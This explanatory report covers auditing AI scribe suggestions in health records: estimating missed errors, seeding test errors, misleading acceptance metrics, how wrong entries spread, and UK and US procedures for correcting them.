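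The calculation assumes that errors the first auditor misses are no harder than others for the second to find. Omissions probably violate that assumption, because auditors who look for mistakes in the note may both overlook a fact that is missing from it. Suppose both auditors miss ten omissions in addition to the 30 errors. The overlap between their findings doesn't change, so the estimate stays at 30 when the true total is 40. The clinicians who confirmed the notes probably missed the same ten, which would make their catch rate 10 of 40 (25%) instead of 10 of 30 (33%).

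The risk of shared blind spots is greatest if the hospital uses two AI checkers as its auditors, because the standard designs that Fox and colleagues tested were poor at detecting omissions. Human auditors may do better, but they can share blind spots too, as the physicians and the software did in Seoul. Having auditors list the facts from the source first should reduce this risk, but the hospital should still treat the capture-recapture estimate as a minimum.

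### Seeded errors

A hospital can measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the AI's suggestions. If it plants 100 and reviewers catch 33, the 95% interval for the catch rate is 25% to 43%. Without planted errors, auditors would have to check more than 3,000 ordinary fields to find 100 wrong suggestions. Planted errors can't measure how often the software is wrong, and they measure the catch rate only for the kinds of error the hospital plants.

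Good seeded errors are hard to make. Fox and colleagues tried 126 times to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, and 55 of the attempts (44%) failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared elsewhere or the note no longer read naturally. Almost a third of the facts they mapped appeared in more than one place. A second person should therefore check every seeded error against the source. The best ones are probably copies of real mistakes from earlier audits, such as an omitted "excluded" or a dose with an extra zero.

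Airport security offers a precedent in software that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of passengers' bags. The system records whether the screener reports the threat and, if so, reveals that it was a test. Evans and colleagues similarly slipped mammograms with known results into radiologists' normal work.

A missed test can do more harm in a health record than at an airport, where the fake gun exists only on the screen. If a reviewer misses a fake penicillin allergy, it could end up in a patient's record and lead a doctor to choose a worse antibiotic. If prescribers can see pending allergies, it could do harm even before anyone confirms it. The patient would bear that risk without having agreed to it or benefiting from the test.

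Hospitals should attach seeded errors only to fictional patients, preferably in a separate copy of the record system with no connection to pharmacy, billing or other hospitals. However, clinicians may recognize a test there and take more care. Placing fictional patients in the ordinary review queue is more realistic, but every seeded item then needs a hidden tag, and a technical block must stop tagged items from reaching the live record. Staff should count the seeds going in and coming out every day and stop the test if the numbers differ. Relying on someone to delete the seeds afterwards isn't enough, because people get distracted.

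To treat staff fairly, the hospital should tell them that it uses seeded errors but not when, show them each result soon afterwards, and keep the scores out of disciplinary files. It should also seed few enough errors that the tests don't take much time away from real patients.

Planting too many errors would also distort the result. Adding 100 seeds to 10,000 suggestions with 300 ordinary errors raises the share of wrong suggestions only from 3% to 4%. But if 20 of the ordinary errors are serious and all 100 seeds are, serious errors become six times as common. People find common targets more easily than rare ones, so reviewers would probably catch a larger share of the seeds than of the serious errors they normally face.

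### Measures that mislead

Some suppliers and hospitals may be tempted to skip the audit and report the acceptance rate as the software's accuracy. The earlier example with 10,000 fields shows what can go wrong:

| | Catch rate 30% | Catch rate 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that are right | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Suggestions that reviewers accept unchanged | 99.1% | 97.3% |
| Signed fields that are right | 97.9% | 99.7% |

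The software is equally accurate in both columns, but reviewers accept more of its output in the column where they miss most of its errors. A hospital that rewarded high acceptance rates would therefore reward careless review.

The percentage of signed fields that are accurate is a valid measure, but it makes the two groups of reviewers look similar. Few managers would worry about the difference between 97.9% and 99.7%, even though it means 210 wrong entries per 10,000 fields instead of 30. Counting the errors that remain after review, grouped by severity, shows the difference much more clearly.

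The number of edits is also a poor measure of caught errors, because clinicians edit drafts for other reasons too. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that they rewrite drafts to suit their specialty's conventions and to withstand scrutiny from billing auditors and lawyers. Guo and colleagues found clinicians turning paragraphs into bullet lists and moving a patient's surgical history under its own heading.

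## Correcting a wrong entry after it has been accepted

By the time somebody finds an error in a signed record, other people and programs may have used it for months. Correcting the entry itself takes a minute or two, but tracing everything that came from it takes much longer. The false diabetes diagnosis from the invented hospital letter could spread in at least eight ways:

| Route | What can happen | Why correcting the problem list may not be enough |
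|---|---|---|
| Later notes | A doctor copies "diabetes" into the next visit note | The copy is ordinary text with no link to the list |
| Automatic lists | A program invites the woman to eye screening, as apparently happened to the London man | An invitation may already be in the post |
| Referrals | A letter to a surgeon mentions diabetes | The surgeon keeps the letter |
| Orders | A doctor orders regular blood tests | The orders stand until someone cancels them |
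| Billing | A claim includes the diabetes code | The insurer keeps the claim |
| Registries | A diabetes register counts her | The register may not remove her |
| Exchange with other organizations | A hospital imports the diagnosis | The hospital may send it back |
| AI summaries | A program lists diabetes among her conditions | Someone may have saved the summary in her record |

A correction can be undone when organizations exchange records. *Digital Tattoos in Infectious Diseases Management* describes deleted allergy entries reappearing when health systems reconcile their records. A returning entry can also look like independent confirmation because it now comes from another hospital.

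Sorin and Klang wrote their letter in response to an editorial on whether evaluations of AI scribes measure what matters. They point out that if a scribe leaves out the reason for a plan, a later clinician may follow the plan without knowing why. They want studies to check whether information was complete and correct each time someone reused it, whether anyone corrected it, and whether it affected care. The letter makes a good case for such studies, but it was not peer reviewed and contains no new data, so it doesn't show how often AI errors spread.

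### What studies of copied text found

The largest body of evidence on how text spreads is about copying by people. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022) covered 104 million notes on nearly two million patients, written at the University of Pennsylvania Health System from 2015 to 2020. The researchers searched each note for runs of ten words that matched an earlier note about the same patient. By this measure, 50.1% of the text was duplicated, and 45.9% of the duplicated text came from a different author. The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020.

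Duplicated text isn't necessarily wrong, and exact matching can't distinguish a copied paragraph from a template's standard phrases. Some of the rise may also come from the method, if the data contained fewer earlier notes to compare with those from 2015.

*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 60,127 progress notes from one intensive care unit, where the copied share of residents' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022. To check whether copied text was correct, one reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes with drug charts, imaging reports and orders, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 149 notes (86%). Omissions made up 61% of the errors, 28% contradicted what staff had done, and 11% were out of date. One note said that staff were stopping a heart drug because the patient had improved, although the patient had since worsened and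 staff had restarted the drug.

Many of these passages were presumably right when first written, unlike a false diagnosis, which was wrong from the start. The study also can't show that copying is worse than typing, because the reviewer didn't check typed text. Only outdated statements became more common as the share of copied text rose, and that correlation was weak (0.22). Still, clinicians interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* admitted forgetting to update copied text, so few of them are likely to check whether it was right in the first place.

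### When another AI reads the error

Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, tested whether AI summaries repeat unsupported diagnoses. They used 300 hospital admissions from MIMIC-III, a research database that predates AI-written notes. One model reworded a passage in a patient's notes, then added a diagnosis absent from the record, phrased as a possibility still under consideration. Another model summarized the hospital stay twice, once from the reworded record and once from the record with the added diagnosis.

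With the main summarizing model, the false possible diagnosis carried over into the summary in 24.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 16.8% to 32.4%) if it was a condition that often accompanies the patient's main illness, and in 16.1% if it was not. The difference could be due to chance. Rates for five other models ranged from 2.5% to 31.2%. When the diagnosis carried over, the summaries almost always still described it as possible. Standard measures of overall quality showed no detectable change, so a hospital that monitored only those measures would miss the problem.

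The diagnoses came from a statistical rule, and a clinician who reviewed 24 of them considered only 14 truly unsupported. Seven of those 14 had carried over, and the clinician thought five of the seven were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in care. An accepted diagnosis appears on a problem list without the word "possible", so AI summaries might repeat it more often, but the experiment didn't test this.

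Liu and colleagues also inserted AI-written summaries into the records until these made up half the text. Another model rated the resulting hospital summaries 0.47 points lower for accuracy, on a five-point scale, than summaries produced when the inserted text was copied from human notes. The effect was modest, about half the normal variation between two runs of the same model.

Staff at Guy's and St Thomas' in London have assessed AI summaries in live use, according to *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients* (2026). Such summaries can introduce errors. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a tool changed the description of a patient's narrowed heart valve from "moderate" to "severe".

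### The correction procedure

The first step is to compare the entry with its source, because the person who reports an error may be mistaken. If the source is gone, the clinician has to rely on the patient and the rest of the record. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, recommends restricting the use of disputed data during the check. For an allergy, it seems safest to leave the warning in place, marked as disputed. *Diagnostic Communication and the Care That Follows* notes that a reaction after the original entry was made can justify keeping the entry.

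A clinician corrects a wrong entry by marking it as entered in error and adding the correct information. NHS England's *Amending patient and service user records* tells staff to keep the original readable, because other professionals may need it to explain decisions they based on it. The MDU's *Should I delete an entry from a patient's records at their request?* (2025), advice from a British medical defence organization, says it must be immediately obvious what changed, who changed it and when. Londonwide LMCs' *Amending medical records*, guidance for London's general practices, says relying on the computer's audit trail alone is unacceptable.

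If the error is kept readable, another extraction tool could misread the correction, because "does not have diabetes", like the consultant's "diabetes excluded", names the condition it rules out. The coded entry therefore also needs the status "entered in error", so that programs can ignore it without interpreting a sentence.

Next, staff search for copies of the entry and for anything people or programs did because of it. The search has to include more than the structured lists. *Using the Electronic Health Record to Facilitate Drug Allergy Delabeling* explains that allergy information also sits in notes, laboratory results and flowsheets that don't connect to the allergy list. A clinician should review each resulting order or prescription, since some may be justified for another reason.

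Staff then notify everyone who received the wrong information, including the patient. Londonwide LMCs advise practices to explain any implications for the patient's health, apologize and document the conversation.

Writing to the other organization often doesn't get its record corrected. Powell, Hearsey and colleagues (2026), in *Outcomes of a penicillin allergy de-labelling implementation intervention in a UK hospital*, followed patients whose penicillin allergy entries a hospital had removed after assessing them. For 138 of these patients, the family doctor's record also listed the allergy. The researchers found evidence that the hospital had told the practice in 94 cases, and practices had acted on 42 of those. Practices updated two more records without any evidence of a message, so fewer than a third of the 138 were corrected. These were old allergy labels, not AI errors, but messages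 about AI errors would take much the same path.

Wrong entries can also return after they are corrected. Monday, Goteti and colleagues (2022) found in *Penicillin allergy reinstatement in a cohort of patients previously delabeled* that staff had re-entered the allergy for 19 of 81 patients, after a median of 94 days. Only one of the 19 had a new reaction. In 18 cases, nobody acknowledged the earlier assessment, and the restored allergy then appeared in a median of 17 notes per patient. *Penicillin Allergy Assessment and Skin Testing in the Outpatient Setting* recommends leaving a placeholder in the allergy section with the date and result of the test. Some systems can also alert anyone who tries to re-enter the allergy.

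The organization should then look for the same fault in other patients' records, starting with entries of the same kind from the same software version. It should report the fault to the vendor and through its safety reporting system, including the source passage, the original suggestion and the version number, but not the patient's identity. Suppliers of AI scribes that don't count as medical devices have no duty under device law to report serious incidents to the MHRA, so a hospital that tells only the vendor can't assume that other hospitals will learn of the fault.

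### What the system must have stored

Most of these steps depend on information that the system saved when it created the entry or sent it elsewhere.

| Question | Information needed |
|---|---|
| Was the entry wrong? | A link to the letter or recording, and the exact passage |
| Did the software or the reviewer make the mistake? | The unedited suggestion and the signed version |
| Who accepted it, and when? | The reviewer's name and the time |
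| Where are the copies? | An identifier that stays with the entry when someone copies or exports it |
| Who may have relied on it? | A log of views, messages and exports, with recipients |
| Which other patients may be affected? | The product and version behind every AI-suggested entry, in a searchable form |

Epic already sorts every character in a note into one of 12 categories by source, which let Grattan's reviewer highlight the copied text. A log of who received the wrong entry may be harder to obtain. US privacy rules entitle patients to a list of disclosures, but the list can omit those made for treatment and payment, which are the most likely to have carried a false diagnosis to another clinic or an insurer.

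### Patients' rights to a correction

In the UK, a patient can ask for a factual error to be corrected, in writing or by telling any member of staff. The organization has one month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex. The right covers facts, so a doctor does not have to rewrite an opinion because the patient disagrees with it. If a diagnosis later proves wrong, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) says the record should probably show both that diagnosis and the final finding.

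If the organization refuses to correct the entry, the patient can have a note of disagreement added and can complain to the ICO or go to court. If it agrees, it must tell each recipient of the wrong data about the correction, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. NHS England warns that staff must not amend a record after someone has requested a full copy, so a patient who wants both a copy and a correction should probably ask for the correction first.

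The US rule, *Amendment of protected health information* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020), gives a hospital 60 days to act on a patient's request for a correction, with one possible 30-day extension. The hospital can refuse if the information is accurate and complete. It can also refuse if another organization created the information, unless the patient has reason to believe that organization is no longer available to correct it. A patient whose false diagnosis has spread to three hospitals may therefore have to start with the hospital that created the entry.

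If the hospital accepts the request, it must link the amendment to the affected records. It must also make reasonable efforts to inform anyone the patient names, and anyone else it knows has the information and might rely on it in a way that harms the patient. Health care organizations that are informed and covered by the same rule must then amend their own records. If the hospital refuses the request, the patient can submit a statement of disagreement, and the hospital must include that statement or a summary of it whenever it discloses the disputed information.

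These rights help only patients who know about the error and persist. In *Users’ Experiences With Online Access to Electronic Health Records*, patients generally found it difficult to get mistakes corrected. US staff interviewed for *Provider and information technology operations staff perspectives* said a provider must approve any change to medical data. This is a sensible safeguard, but the approving provider may be the person who accepted the wrong entry. NHS England tells clinicians who find an error themselves to correct it as soon as possible.

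### A false penicillin allergy found after six months

Suppose the doctor whose patient said that his daughter gets a rash from penicillin had pressed "Accept all" on 2 March. On 2 September, he returns with an infected leg, and the prescribing software warns against the usual penicillin. He says that his daughter has the allergy. By then, it has spread:

| Date | Where the false allergy went |
|---|---|
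| 2 March | The practice's allergy list and the signed visit note |
| 20 April | A referral for knee pain, from which the hospital added it to its own list |
| 11 June | A note about a chest infection, for which a doctor avoided amoxicillin, a penicillin |
| 30 June | The hospital's letter back to the practice |
| 15 August | An AI summary saved in his record |

The practice deleted the recording after the doctor signed the note, so she can't check what the patient said in March. She asks whether he has ever reacted to penicillin, including since March. He hasn't, and his record shows two earlier courses of amoxicillin, which he remembers finishing without trouble. The hospital's letter isn't independent evidence of the allergy, because the hospital got that information from the practice's own referral. If he were unsure, she should arrange an allergy assessment before changing anything.

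She marks the allergy as entered in error, notes that the reaction was his daughter's, and leaves a placeholder in the allergy section. She searches for "penicillin" and finds it in both visit notes, the referral, the hospital's letter and the AI summary. She adds a linked correction to each and has the software produce a new summary. She also asks whether the June antibiotic course, now long finished, caused any side effects, since Powell and colleagues note that the alternatives to penicillin carry a greater risk of them.

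The practice writes to the hospital and the pharmacy, asks both to confirm the change, and calls two weeks later to check. The doctor apologizes to the patient and gives him a written statement to show other clinicians.

Since January, staff have accepted 160 allergies suggested by the same version of the scribe. The practice first checks 12 patients whose notes mention a relative's allergy or whose records show they had taken the drug before, and finds three more false entries. It reports all four to the vendor and through its safety reporting system. The recordings are gone, so staff can check the other 148 only by asking the patients. The practice adds a reminder to each record for the next visit.
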